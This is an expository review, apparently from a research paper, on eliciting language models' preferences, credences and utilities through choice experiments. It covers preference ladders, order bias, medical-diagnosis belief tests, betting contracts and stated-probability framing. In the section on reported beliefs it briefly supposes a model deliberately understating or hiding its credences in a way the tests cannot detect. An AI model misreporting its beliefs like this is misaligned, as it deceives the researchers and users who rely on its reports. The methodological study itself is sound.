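If someone prefers A to B, they should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used this principle to test whether models have the coherent preferences that Mazeika and colleagues attributed to them. They took descriptions from the earlier study and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, making seven-step ladders from worst to best. They kept 100 ladders on which GPT-5.5 reproduced the intended order.

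They then asked models to choose between each step and 30 fixed statements, with 20 answers per pair and the order of the options swapped for half of them. For each ladder and each statement, this gives seven frequencies. A coherent model should never choose a higher step less often than a lower one. The table shows how often the frequencies passed this test for six models, with and without written reasoning before the answer:

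| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

The average over all 16 configurations was 59.5%. But when the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the higher one 97.3% of the time on average. A model might therefore prefer step 5 to step 4, and step 4 to some other statement, but prefer that other statement to step 5.

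Beliefs can't easily explain such a cycle. If a model doubted the more extravagant descriptions, its doubts would lower their desirability in every comparison, including those within the ladder. Each description would still have a single desirability, and no set of such numbers fits a cycle. The cycle could arise if the other statement in a comparison changes what the model assumes about the situation. But then a description's utility would depend on what it is compared with, and one fitted number could not represent it.

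The pass rates make the models look less consistent than they are, because a single reversal anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. A model that got each of the six steps right 92% of the time, independently, would pass only about 61% of the tests (0.92⁶). Ajayi and colleagues also found that, on about 95% of the ladders, knowing the step helped to predict held-out choices. So most models respond to improvements, but not reliably enough to preserve the whole order.

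This may also explain why Mazeika and colleagues found so few cycles. Three descriptions picked at random usually differ a lot in value, so a model seldom ranks them inconsistently. Neighbouring steps on a ladder are close in value, so small inconsistencies are more likely to reverse their order.

In other ways, the test is too easy. A model that never picks any step over a particular statement has seven frequencies of zero, which count as a pass. This may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, whose choices changed little from step to step. With reasoning, its frequencies had a statistically reliable trend in only 58% of tests. Opus also wrote the ladders, which may have given it an advantage. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that models may be unable to tell some neighbouring steps apart.

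The results count more against the claim that coherence grows with capability. GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, passed 60.0% of the tests, slightly more than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Reasoning helped five of the six models in the table but made GLM-4.5 less consistent.

Ajayi and colleagues also report that models were least consistent about religion and personal freedom, and most consistent about life and species. They suggest that the models reproduce real disagreements in their training data. This is possible, but the evidence is limited because only one ladder concerned religion, three concerned personal freedom and four concerned life and species.

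### Always answering "A"

Swapping the order of two options often changes which one a model picks. Mazeika and colleagues found that when GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" in both orders, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". They argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to pick a letter. In their example, GPT-4o always answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It picked the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000.

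If a model answers "A" in both orders of the options, averaging the two orders gives a 50% preference for each option. The researchers found that utilities fitted to these averages predicted held-out choices much better than utilities fitted without averaging, and they regard this as strong evidence that giving the same letter in both orders expresses indifference.

But we would expect the same improvement if models tended to favour one letter. Suppose the log-odds of answering "A" equal the utility of option A minus the utility of option B, plus 3 for this tendency. If one option is better by 0.5, the model picks it 97% of the time when it is option A, but only 8% of the time when it is option B. Averaged over the two orders, the model picks the better option 52% of the time. Averaging would therefore improve the predictions even though the model is not indifferent.

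In this example, averaging recovers the order of the options but not how much they differ in utility. If the real difference is 0.5, the language model would pick the better option 62% of the time without the habit, but the average is 52%. A researcher who fits a softmax model to that average will infer a difference of 0.09. If the real difference is 6, the average is 97.6%, and he will infer 3.7. The second difference is 12 times as large as the first, but it will seem about 40 times as large.

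A forced choice can't distinguish indifference from having no preference. A model might consider a comparison between two groups' lives meaningless or objectionable, but it still has to answer with a letter. If it always answers "A", whichever option it labels, the fitting procedure treats the two options as equally good.

Savage's test for indifference, which adds a small bonus to one option, would help here. If GPT-4o was indifferent between $3,000 and the car, it should have taken $3,100 over the car, but the published example goes straight to $10,000. If GPT-4o kept answering "A" for every sum from $2,000 to $6,000, say, no particular sum would be its price for the car. The same problem could affect exchange rates between lives, because a rate of ten to one might be the middle of a wide range in which the model has no preference.

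Researchers could add the answers "equally good" and "no preference". They could also report how much a quantity must change before the model's answer stops depending on the order of the options.

### A later study of GPT-5.1

*How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) applied the method to GPT-5.1, a model from November 2025. A panel of education experts helped develop 48 principles for the use of AI in teaching. Autenrieth turned each principle into three scenarios: one that follows it, one that is neutral and one that violates it. GPT-5.1 compared all 10,296 pairs of these 144 scenarios ten times each, five times in each order.

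The model's choices were free of cycles in 99.78% of randomly chosen triples, and the fitted utilities matched 92.79% of its preferences. These figures are similar to those for the best models in the 2025 study, although the scenarios were different. They cover only one model and one subject, and many of the comparisons were probably easy, because a third of the scenarios were written to violate a principle of good teaching.

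Autenrieth followed Mazeika and colleagues in interpreting a change of answer between the two orders as a weak preference, so the uncertainty about constant letters applies here too. The utilities may also depend on the model's beliefs. In one scenario, an AI tutor shows a pupil several examples and asks what pattern they share. In another, it explains the rule first and then sets exercises. A model that prefers the first scenario because it values discovery for its own sake would give the same answers as one that prefers it because it believes pupils taught this way remember more.

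## Can a model's beliefs be elicited first and its utilities recovered from them?

Ramsey could calculate the traveller's credence once he knew the traveller's utilities. Conversely, a researcher who knows a language model's credences can work out its utilities from its decisions. Several groups have tried to get the credences by asking the model for them. In the basic method, they ask for a probability in one conversation and a decision about the same case in another, so that neither answer can influence the other. They then look for the utilities that would make the decisions best for an agent who believed the reported probabilities.

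### Why the belief matters

Suppose a model has to decide whether a patient is ill. A missed case costs *M* and a false alarm costs *F*, and a correct diagnosis costs nothing. If the model's credence that the patient is ill is *p*, diagnosing illness has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and ruling it out has an expected cost of *pM*. The two are equal at some threshold *t*, where

*M*/*F* = (1 − *t*)/*t*

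If the model diagnoses illness whenever it reports a probability above 0.2, the researcher will conclude that it treats a missed case as 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as bad as a false alarm. But if the model acts on a credence of 0.4 when it reports 0.2, the correct ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The decisions are the same in both cases, so they can't show which ratio is right.

### Two tests of a reported belief

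Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked whether a researcher can check reported probabilities against decisions without knowing the model's utilities. They consider a broad class of agents who choose each option *a* with some probability *q*(*a*), and who set these probabilities to maximise

Σ *q*(*a*) × (expected utility of *a*) − *C*(*q*)

Here *C* is a convex penalty that can make the agent spread its choices over several options. One penalty produces the softmax rule, and another describes an agent reluctant to depart from a default policy. If an agent of this kind reports the credences it acts on, its decisions must pass two tests.

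A model passes the first test if its decisions don't help us predict the truth once we know its reports. Suppose a model reports a 0.3 probability of illness for every patient in a group. Half the patients are older and half are younger, and 40% of the older patients and 20% of the younger ones are ill. If the model diagnoses illness only in the older patients, its decisions help predict who is ill, even though its reports are all the same. It seems to have used information about the patients that it left out of its reports.

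A model that reported random numbers and made random decisions would pass this test, so Yamin and colleagues need a second one. As the reported probability of illness rises, the model's choices must shift towards options that are relatively better if the patient is ill. Each option's score is its utility if the patient is ill minus its utility if the patient is well. The average score, weighted by how often the model picks each option, must not fall as the reported probability rises. If a missed case lowers utility by 4, a false alarm by 1 and deferring the decision by 0.5, the score is 1 for diagnosing illness, 0 for deferring and −4 for ruling illness out.

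The researcher doesn't know these utility differences, so a computer searches for any set of them that passes the test. This makes the test lenient: a model that diagnosed illness less often as its stated probability of illness rose would also pass, because its choices fit an agent that prefers wrong diagnoses.

Yamin and colleagues proved that the two conditions are jointly necessary and sufficient (for a slightly wider class of penalties than the original definition allows). If the reports and decisions meet both, some agent of this kind believes exactly what the model reports and would produce the same pattern of reports, decisions and true outcomes. If they fail either condition, no such agent exists, whatever its utilities. So a researcher who sees only this pattern has no stricter test without further assumptions about utility.

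### Why utility may not depend on the evidence

In these tests, the utility of a decision can depend on whether the patient is ill, but not on the evidence about the patient. Without this restriction, a researcher could explain any behaviour with a utility function that rewards whatever the model does, like Armstrong and Mindermann's reward function, without supposing that the model has any beliefs about illness.

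Under this restriction, a model can fail the first test even if it reports its credences accurately. In the example with older and younger patients, this would happen if the model had a credence of 0.3 for everyone but assigned lower utility to a missed case in an older person. Yamin and colleagues accept this because they see no observable difference between a preference that tracks illness through the evidence and a belief about illness. They count anything in the decisions that helps to predict illness as part of the model's belief.

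### Results on four medical tasks

They ran the tests on GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all released in 2025. The models assessed patients for structural heart disease, diabetes, fever and colic. The first two tasks used public patient data, and the other two used statistical models built by a pediatrics expert. Each task had 200 cases, each repeated five times.

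For each case, the researchers used one prompt to ask the model for the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate prompt, they asked whether it could make a decision, and what it would decide if it had to. If the model answered "No" when asked whether it could decide, they counted that as deferring.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test. To see how much the reports had left out, Yamin and colleagues trained one statistical model to predict illness from the report alone and another to predict it from the report and the decision. The table shows how much the decision reduced the average squared error, along with the results of the second test:

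| Model | Average reduction in error | Tasks on which it clearly passed the second test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

The reduction was clearly above zero in only half of the 16 combinations and was largest, at about 30%, for Llama on diabetes. On the second test, nine combinations clearly passed, six were consistent with choices that stayed level or rose, and only Llama's decisions about fever violated the condition. No model clearly passed on diabetes.

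Failing the first test in 16 cases out of 16 is less damning than it sounds. When the researchers repeated a question, the reported probabilities typically varied by about 0.1. Suppose a model reports 0.4 for a patient in one conversation, but in another reaches a credence of 0.6 and acts on it. If both numbers are imperfect readings of the same evidence, the decision will add information about the truth beyond what the report gives, even though the model was honest both times. We should therefore expect some failure of the first test whenever the report and the decision come from separate conversations.

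Ordinary overconfidence can't explain the failures. Yamin and colleagues corrected the reports to match the actual rates of illness and reran the first test. All 16 combinations still failed, 15 of them by more than before.

They also told the models that a squared-error rule would score their estimates, which rewards honest reports. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, this changed the reports about as much as repeating the question did. Llama's reports changed by about 0.22, more than twice its usual variation.

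Another check was whether the models' credences obeyed the laws of probability. A model's credence that a patient is ill should equal the average of its credences given each possible value of another fact, such as the patient's age group, weighted by how likely it considers each value. The models were usually much further from this equality than a statistical baseline was, and those that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one. So the numbers a model reports can guide its decisions even if they violate the laws of probability.

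### Recovering the costs

In a follow-up, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, used the same tasks and models to estimate costs. With *D* as the cost of deferring, the expected costs are

- diagnose illness: (1 − *p*)*F*
- rule out illness: *pM*
- defer: *D*

An agent that made no errors would have two thresholds. With *F* = 1, *M* = 4 and *D* = 0.5, it would rule out illness below *p* = 0.125, diagnose it above 0.5 and defer in between. A researcher who knew both thresholds could recover the ratios between *F*, *M* and *D*. The upper threshold gives *D*/*F* = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the lower one gives *M*/*D* = 1/0.125 = 8, so *M*/*F* = 8 × 0.5 = 4.

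Since real models are less consistent, the researchers assumed a softmax rule, which makes decisions with lower expected costs more likely. They used the reported probability as *p* and searched for the costs that made the observed decisions most likely. They interpreted only the ratios between the costs, since softmax choices don't determine the overall scale.

The formula assumes that deferring is equally bad whether or not the patient is ill. This is questionable, since a delay could be much worse for someone with heart disease than for someone without it.

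The researchers also asked the models to state the costs themselves, once for the condition in general and once for each particular patient. They then counted how often each set of costs, combined with the reported probabilities, implied the decision that the model had actually made:

| Model | Stated costs, in general | Stated costs, for the patient | Recovered costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
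| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the models cannot accurately describe the costs behind their decisions. The gap is large for three of the four models, but the comparison favours the recovered costs because the researchers had fitted them to the same decisions. Also, the prompt asked the model to help design a system for diagnosing the condition, and then asked what it thought "the relative costs should be", not what costs it used. Someone could answer this sincerely and still decide differently in practice.

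A high score doesn't always mean the recovered costs are informative. The researchers report that some models almost always deferred, so the recovered cost of deferring was close to zero. A cost of zero correctly predicts that the model will always defer, but the decisions then show almost nothing about how it compares a missed case with a false alarm. This is probably why GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 98.6% on diabetes with its recovered costs and 0% with its stated ones.

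Deferring may not have been a choice, because the prompt, "Can you make a decision", is a question about ability. A model may answer "No" because the description contains too little information, without weighing the downside of deferring against that of making a mistake.

### Telling the model the probability

If the method separates beliefs from costs, a researcher should be able to change one without changing the other. Yamin and colleagues tested this by adding the correct probability of illness to the decision prompt. They then scored the decisions against the patients' true conditions, using several sets of costs as benchmarks.

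They first predicted how much the added probability would reduce the total cost if it changed only the model's beliefs, by calculating the best decisions for an agent with the correct probabilities and the costs recovered earlier. The correlation between the predicted and actual reductions was −0.26, so the decisions tended to improve slightly less where the predicted reduction was larger. When the researchers instead used costs re-estimated from the new decisions, the correlation rose to 0.75.

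They conclude that the added probabilities changed the models' effective preferences as well as their beliefs. The models acted as if deferring had become more costly. But the second figure is not a true prediction, because it uses costs fitted to the same decisions whose effect it is supposed to predict.

The recovered utilities can also change when the model's real utilities stay the same. Suppose again that a model's credence is 0.4 when it reports 0.2, and that it treats a missed case as 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. It diagnoses illness when its reported probability is above 0.2, so the researcher recovers a ratio of 4. Now suppose the prompt states a probability for each patient, and the model believes it. The model diagnoses illness only when the stated probability is above 0.4, so the researcher recovers a ratio of 1.5. He will conclude that stating the probability made missed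 cases matter less to the model, but the ratio changed because he had the wrong credences the first time.

Another version of the experiment makes this explanation more plausible. The researchers gave each model the probability it had reported in the earlier conversation. If the model had already been acting on that probability, the reminder should have changed nothing. But the recovered costs changed considerably, and the share of decisions that matched them rose from 61–82% to 85–100%. So the reports probably didn't accurately reflect what had guided the original decisions.

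Another possible explanation is the wording of the question. A model may respond that it can't make a decision about a patient from a short description, but that it can when the prompt includes a number. Researchers could check this by asking the model whether to diagnose the patient now or order further tests, which would make deferring a real option.

Stating costs in the prompt worked better. The recovered ratios usually moved towards the stated ones, although some overshot and some moved the wrong way. The correlation between predicted and actual improvements was 0.56 when the researchers assumed the models had adopted the stated costs, and 0.91 when they re-estimated the costs from the new decisions.

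### How far errors in the reports matter

Yamin and colleagues checked whether errors in the reports could have distorted the recovered costs:

- They added random noise that changed the reports by about 10% on average. The typical cost ratio from the original prompt changed by at most 2.5%.
- They averaged five reports for each patient instead of using one. The typical ratio changed by less than 2%.
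- They asked for the probabilities with a set of costs in the prompt. The typical ratio of missed cases to false alarms changed by between 0.12 and 0.20 for GPT-5 and DeepSeek, but by 0.59 for Llama.

The first two checks show that random errors do little harm, since they mostly cancel over many patients. Errors that all go in the same direction don't cancel, and in the threshold example, reports that were always half the model's credence changed the ratio from 1.5 to 4.

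The two tests of reported beliefs would not detect this either. The first test compares patients with the same report, and when there are only two possible states, such as ill and well, the second uses only the order of the reports. Halving every report changes neither which patients share a report nor the order of the reports. A model that always reported half its credence, or the square of its credence, would therefore do exactly as well on both tests as an honest one.

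The softmax formula gives the researcher a little more information. If the model can only diagnose illness or rule it out, halved reports fit its decisions as well as honest ones, but with a ratio of 4 instead of 1.5. If it can also defer, halved reports fit worse, but only because the formula assumes that deferring is equally bad for ill and healthy patients. Without that assumption, they again fit perfectly.

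Comparing the reports with the facts doesn't show whether the reports are sincere. If 40% of the patients for whom the model reports 0.2 turn out to be ill, the model may be hiding what it believes, or it may sincerely underestimate the risk. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests could not rule out deliberate deception by a sophisticated agent, and say that a pass is closer to a failure to disprove the report than to a proof of it. The method therefore recovers a model's costs only relative to its reports. A model could seem more worried about missed cases than it is by consistently understating its credences.

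### Contracts with a dollar at stake

The same difficulty affects estimates of how risk-averse a model is. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of nine contracts to solve coding problems. For each contract, the model reported its probability of success and decided whether to accept. If it accepted, it gained $1 for success and lost $1 for failure. The researchers chose the problems so that the model could solve about half of them.

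All the models were overconfident and stayed so after repeated failures. But Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were approximately rational given the probabilities they reported. They also fitted a utility function to each model's decisions and found that the models were generally risk-averse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, soon learned to accept only about half of the contracts, although the chances of success it reported fell much less.

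Suppose a model accepts contracts only when it reports a probability above 0.8. If it believes its reports, losing a dollar must matter 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as much to it as gaining one. But a model that has just failed several times may have learned that its estimates are too high. If its credence is 0.5 when it reports 0.8, it isn't averse to risk. Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that the reports may not match a "true confidence" behind the decisions. They reply that the reports strongly predict the decisions, but they would also do so if the model discounted every report in the same way.

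### Inferring one belief from many answers

Researchers can reduce their reliance on a single report by asking about the same case in many ways. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, collected 16 answers about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a hidden-role party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Three were probability judgements and 13 were decisions. The researchers assumed that a single hidden number, the model's degree of belief, underlay all 16 answers, and tested whether a value inferred from some answers predicted the others.

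For the most capable models, the predictions ranked two cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the best models, one reported probability provided over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance that all the other answers provided together. Weaker models' reports were much less informative.

These results mainly support the order of the reported probabilities. To assign numbers to the hidden belief, Smolin and Wilder assumed that a model's reported probability equals its belief on average. If a model always reported half its actual credence, they would infer beliefs half as large as the real ones and predict its other answers about equally well.

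Their decision prompts provide better evidence about the numbers, because many specified how bad one error was relative to the other. In some, a missed case was 2, 4, 9 or 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Others described a bet with equivalent payoffs or gave the probability above which to act. A model told that a missed case is 4 times as bad should act when its credence is above 0.2. If it reports its credences honestly, it will start acting at a reported probability of 0.2, but if it halves them, it will start at 0.1.

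Of the three models whose thresholds the researchers displayed, GPT-5.6 Terra was the strongest, and it switched close to the instructed thresholds however the prompt described the problem. The weaker models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B, switched further from them. The probability at which models accepted a bet was often higher than the probability at which they made an equivalent decision. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain this difference.

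The result for GPT-5.6 Terra is the best evidence so far that a model's reports can have the right scale. This assumes that the model adopted the stated costs, since a model that halved its credences and also misjudged the costs could switch at the same point. The result may also apply only to prompts that state a rule, because a capable model can estimate a probability and compare it with a given threshold but may not do so when a prompt just asks for a diagnosis.

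Smolin and Wilder also found a way to deal with beliefs that change from one conversation to the next. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case without giving a probability, then made several copies of the conversation and asked each copy for one. They did this for five separate pieces of reasoning per case. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities reported for a case. Answers also generally predicted one another better when they came from copies with the same reasoning. A researcher could therefore let a model reason about a patient once, then ask one copy for a probability and another for a decision, so that both copies start from the same reasoning and neither sees the other's answer.

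## Does a language model adopt the probabilities stated in a prompt?

A researcher who doesn't trust a model's reported probabilities can try to measure its credences from its choices, as Anscombe and Aumann's observer did with a roulette wheel. In a prompt, the researcher replaces the wheel with a stated probability, such as a 30% chance of winning a prize. The method works only if the model then chooses as if its credence in winning were 0.3.

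### Matching an event with a stated chance

Suppose a researcher wants to know how likely a model thinks it is to rain in Madrid next Friday. He offers it two options:

- $100 if it rains in Madrid next Friday, otherwise nothing
- an *x*% chance of $100, otherwise nothing

He starts at *x* = 5 and goes up in steps of 5, asking each question several times in new conversations, with the options in both orders. The model should bet on rain when *x* is low and take the stated chance when *x* is high. If it switches at 30%, and its credences match the stated chances, then its credence in rain is 0.3, regardless of how much it values $100.

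Now suppose that the model acts as if every stated chance were halfway between the stated figure and 50%:

| Stated chance | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the model acts on | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% |

Suppose a language model treats a stated 30% chance of winning a prize as a 40% chance. If its credence in rain is 0.4, it will value that stated chance the same as a bet that pays the same prize if it rains. As the researcher raises the stated chance, the model switches away from the bet on rain at 30%, so the researcher wrongly reports a credence of 0.3.

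He can repeat the procedure with $10, a book or a bicycle as the prize. If the model switches at 30% every time, the choice of prize doesn't affect the result, as Savage's P4 requires. But this agreement doesn't show that the model adopts the stated chances, because it treats 30% as 40% whatever the prize. The agreement also wouldn't reveal whether the event changes the value of all the prizes in the same way. If the event were a financial crash, for example, every sum of money might matter more to the model if it happened.

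The researcher could also check whether the measured credences add up to 100%, but he needs at least three possible outcomes to detect the error this way. With only rain and no rain, the model matches its credence of 0.4 in rain with a stated 30% and its credence of 0.6 in no rain with a stated 70%, so the total is still 100%. Suppose instead that its credences are 0.4 for rain, 0.3 for a cloudy day without rain and 0.3 for a clear day. It matches them with stated chances of 30%, 10% and 10%, which add up to only 50%. This shows him that something is wrong, though the problem could be the model's credences rather than its treatment of stated chances.

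The error arises because the model distorts the stated chance but not its own credence. If it distorted both in the same way, the distortions would cancel and it would switch at the correct value of 40%.

### Weighting, doubt and the presence of a number

A model might treat 30% as 40% because it weights numbers unevenly, as people do when they give small chances too much weight. Or it might doubt the number. A model that gives equal weight to the prompt and to its own prior guess of 50% would act on exactly the chances in the table above. It might also react to the presence of a number rather than its size, for instance by choosing whichever option has a precise figure. These explanations predict different choices:

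| Explanation | If the stated chance changes | If the same chance applies to a different subject |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven weighting | choices change, but at the wrong points | the model switches at the same point |
| Doubt | choices change, but at the wrong points | the switch moves, depending on what the model already believes |
| Presence of a number | choices stay the same | choices stay the same |

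To test whether a model doubts stated probabilities, a researcher could offer it $100 if an event happens, state that the chance is 30%, and vary whether the event is a win on a lottery machine, the success of a common operation or a volcanic eruption. If the model already believes that the operation succeeds 90% of the time, it may treat 30% as too low, but it has no such reason to doubt the figure for the lottery machine. The researcher could also add evidence for the stated figure, such as the results of a thousand trials, which should reduce doubt but not uneven weighting. A model that doubts all stated chances equally would still look like one that weights them unevenly.

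The choice of scenario can affect a model's decisions for other reasons. In *An Analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, Payne (2025) gave five language models risky choices in a range of scenarios, then the same kind of choice as a bare mathematical expression. He concluded that a scenario's description partly shapes a model's appetite for risk. That could be because the model does not adopt the stated probabilities in some scenarios, or because the outcomes matter more in some than in others. Keeping the prize the same in every scenario would help to separate these explanations.

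To find out how a model weights numbers, a researcher needs prizes whose utilities he has measured without using those numbers. Comparing one stated chance with another isn't enough, because any model that gives more weight to larger numbers will prefer a 40% chance of $100 to a 30% chance. Ramsey's midpoints can supply the prizes needed, provided the model treats a coin toss as an even chance. On the earlier scale, where the holiday has utility 1, a prize halfway between the book and the pen has utility 0.375. A model that takes stated chances at face value should find this prize as good as a 37.5% chance of the holiday, whereas the model in the example would find it as good as a 25% chance.

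Helzner's method that uses lotteries with known probabilities assumes that the agent adopts those probabilities. It also assumes that the agent is equally sensitive to differences in expected utility whether the probabilities are stated or its own. He mentions a version that drops the second assumption, but his trials on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet test neither assumption because they used the simpler method without such lotteries.

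### Tests of the axioms

If a model ignored stated chances or used them inconsistently, it would probably violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families for completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity (the Archimedean axiom). Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than those that didn't.

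To test continuity, the researchers had the model choose between a sure $20 and a gamble with a *p*% chance of $30 and $10 otherwise. They varied *p* from 0 to 100 in steps of 5 and told the model to maximise its monetary gain. A model did well if it switched only once, at any value of *p*. A model that switched at 20% would therefore do well, although one following the instruction should switch at 50%.

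Where the model switches could show how it weights the stated chances, because the instruction specifies what it should value. If the sure sum were $18, a model that followed the instruction and took the chances at face value would switch at 40%, while the model in the example would switch at 30%. But a model that calculates correctly when told to maximise money may treat stated chances differently without that instruction.

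The published example of the independence test is even less informative about how a model weights probabilities. The choice is between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. The first option is better for any positive weight the model gives to the 67% chance.

The prizes may also have no value to a model. In one published transcript, Qwen3-8B had to choose between $20 and $30. It wrote in its reasoning that the correct answer was probably "Indifferent" because it couldn't receive money, but then answered that it preferred $30. This answer fits a preference for more money, but it could also be a guess at what the user expected.

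### Choosing between a gamble and a sure sum

Tak and colleagues also offered models a choice between a sure sum and a chance of winning money, without telling them to maximise anything. The sure sums ranged from $10 to $100 and the stated chances from 30% to 70%. They set each prize so that the gamble's expected value was 5% to 15% above or below the sure sum.

With reasoning, Qwen3-4B, a model much smaller than the leading ones, almost always chose the option with the higher expected value. Without reasoning, the models' choices often hardly depended on the difference in expected value. A model that reacted only to the presence of a number would behave this way, but so would one that simply avoids gambles. The design makes it hard to tell these explanations apart because the prize and the chance changed together. For example, a gamble whose expected value is 5% more than a sure $50 pays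 $175 at a 30% chance but $75 at a 70% chance. Keeping the prize at $100 and raising the chance from 5% to 95% would be a clearer test.

The researchers then estimated how much weight the models gave to each stated chance. They assumed that a sum of money *x* has utility *x* to the power ρ, and that a stated chance *p* has the weight

*w*(*p*) = exp(−β(−ln *p*)^α)

If α and β are both 1, *w*(*p*) = *p*, so the model uses the stated probability unchanged. The fitted curve for Qwen3-4B with reasoning was close to that line.

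This is encouraging, but weighting and utility can offset each other. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) points out that the sure sum a person finds as good as a gamble reflects both. In Tak and colleagues' model, the sure sum *S* that matches a chance *p* of winning *G* is

*S* = *G* × exp(−(β/ρ)(−ln *p*)^α)

so these sums reveal only the ratio of β to ρ. The observer had the same problem with Bob, whose low bids fitted either caution or quickly diminishing utility, and gambles that guarantee some money would help here too.

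When prompted to act as if it were afraid, Qwen3-4B almost never gambled, so the fitted curve gave even high stated chances a low weight. The model may have assigned a lower probability to winning, or it may have predicted that a frightened person would refuse to gamble. The fitted curve is consistent with both explanations.

### Stated chances and past results

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people choices based on three pairs of gambles. Some prompts stated the chances, and others listed 20 or 100 past results, such as 15 payments of $100 and 5 of nothing. The researchers fitted a weighting parameter, γ, to the choices. A value of 1 means no distortion, and a value below 1 means small chances get too much weight.

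| | γ with stated chances | γ with past results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Olmo-3-32B-Think | 1.16 | 1.07 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.17 | 0.74 |
| People | 0.79 | 0.92 |

Many values of γ probably fit the choices about equally well, because the experiment used only three basic pairs of gambles. When the chances were stated, the fitted formula predicted the choices of GPT-5.1 and Olmo-3-32B-Think almost perfectly, although their values of γ are on opposite sides of 1. It is therefore doubtful that GPT-5.1 distorts stated chances but reads past results almost perfectly, as these figures would mean if taken literally. Its choices also matched those of an expected-payoff maximiser slightly less well when it was given past results.

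The human estimates depend heavily on the formula. When Ge and colleagues used another standard version of it, with a similar overall fit, γ for people facing stated chances fell from 0.79 to 0.13. They warn that the data may not identify the parameters and recommend relying on broader comparisons.

Reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1, usually chose the higher expected payoff, and the order of the options hardly affected their choices. The choices of conversational models, such as GPT-4.1, depended much more on the order and on whether the prompt gave stated chances or past results. Some difference between stated chances and past results is reasonable, since 20 results rarely match the underlying chance exactly and leave some doubt about it. But a model that uses stated chances correctly should not change its choice because the options have swapped places.

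### The same chance in different words

Conversational models were also sensitive to whether the prompt described outcomes as gains or losses. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) studied this in more detail in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*. In one scenario, a disease threatens 600 people, and the model can save 200 for certain or take a 1-in-3 chance of saving all 600. Another version describes the safe option as 400 people dying for certain. The chance was 1 in 3 in two of the study's four scenarios and between 10% and 50% in the other two. All six models answered without reasoning first.

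Every model chose the safe option less often when the prompt described losses. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 100% to 38%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 84% to 5%. The smallest drop was 27 percentage points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Letting the models read more about the options usually reduced the difference, but most of the added information was unfavorable to the gamble.

Uneven weighting alone can't explain these results, because the stated chance is the same in both versions. The wording must change either how much the outcomes matter to the model or how it treats the number. The matching procedure could help distinguish these explanations, because both of its options have the same prize and a change in the prize's value would cancel out. If the model's switch point moved when the researcher described the prize as avoiding a loss, the wording would be affecting how the model treats the stated chance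 or how likely it considers the event.

The way a probability is worded can also affect a model's answer. Chandramouli and Gernand describe a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues in which seven models gave advice about high-stakes decisions. Stating the same probability as a gain or as a loss changed the category of the advice in about a third of cases, mostly to or from an uncertain answer. Putting the probabilities into a standard form made the models less sensitive to this difference in wording.

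### Urns with unknown contents

In the matching procedure, only one option has a stated chance, so a model that prefers known chances will seem less confident of the event than it is. Tak and colleagues tested for this preference with two urns, one containing 25 red and 25 black balls and the other containing 50 red and black balls in an unspecified mixture. The model could win a sum such as $30 by drawing a red ball from the urn it chose.

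Most of the models chose the known urn almost every time. Olmo3-7B without reasoning seemed to have no preference, but it was mostly following the order of the options. Qwen3-8B's choices were erratic. Tak and colleagues describe the preference for the known urn as far stronger than people's typically is. People don't always avoid unknown chances. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) found that people's choices were as consistent with expected utility when the chances were unknown as when they were known, though there was more for other theories to explain when they were unknown.

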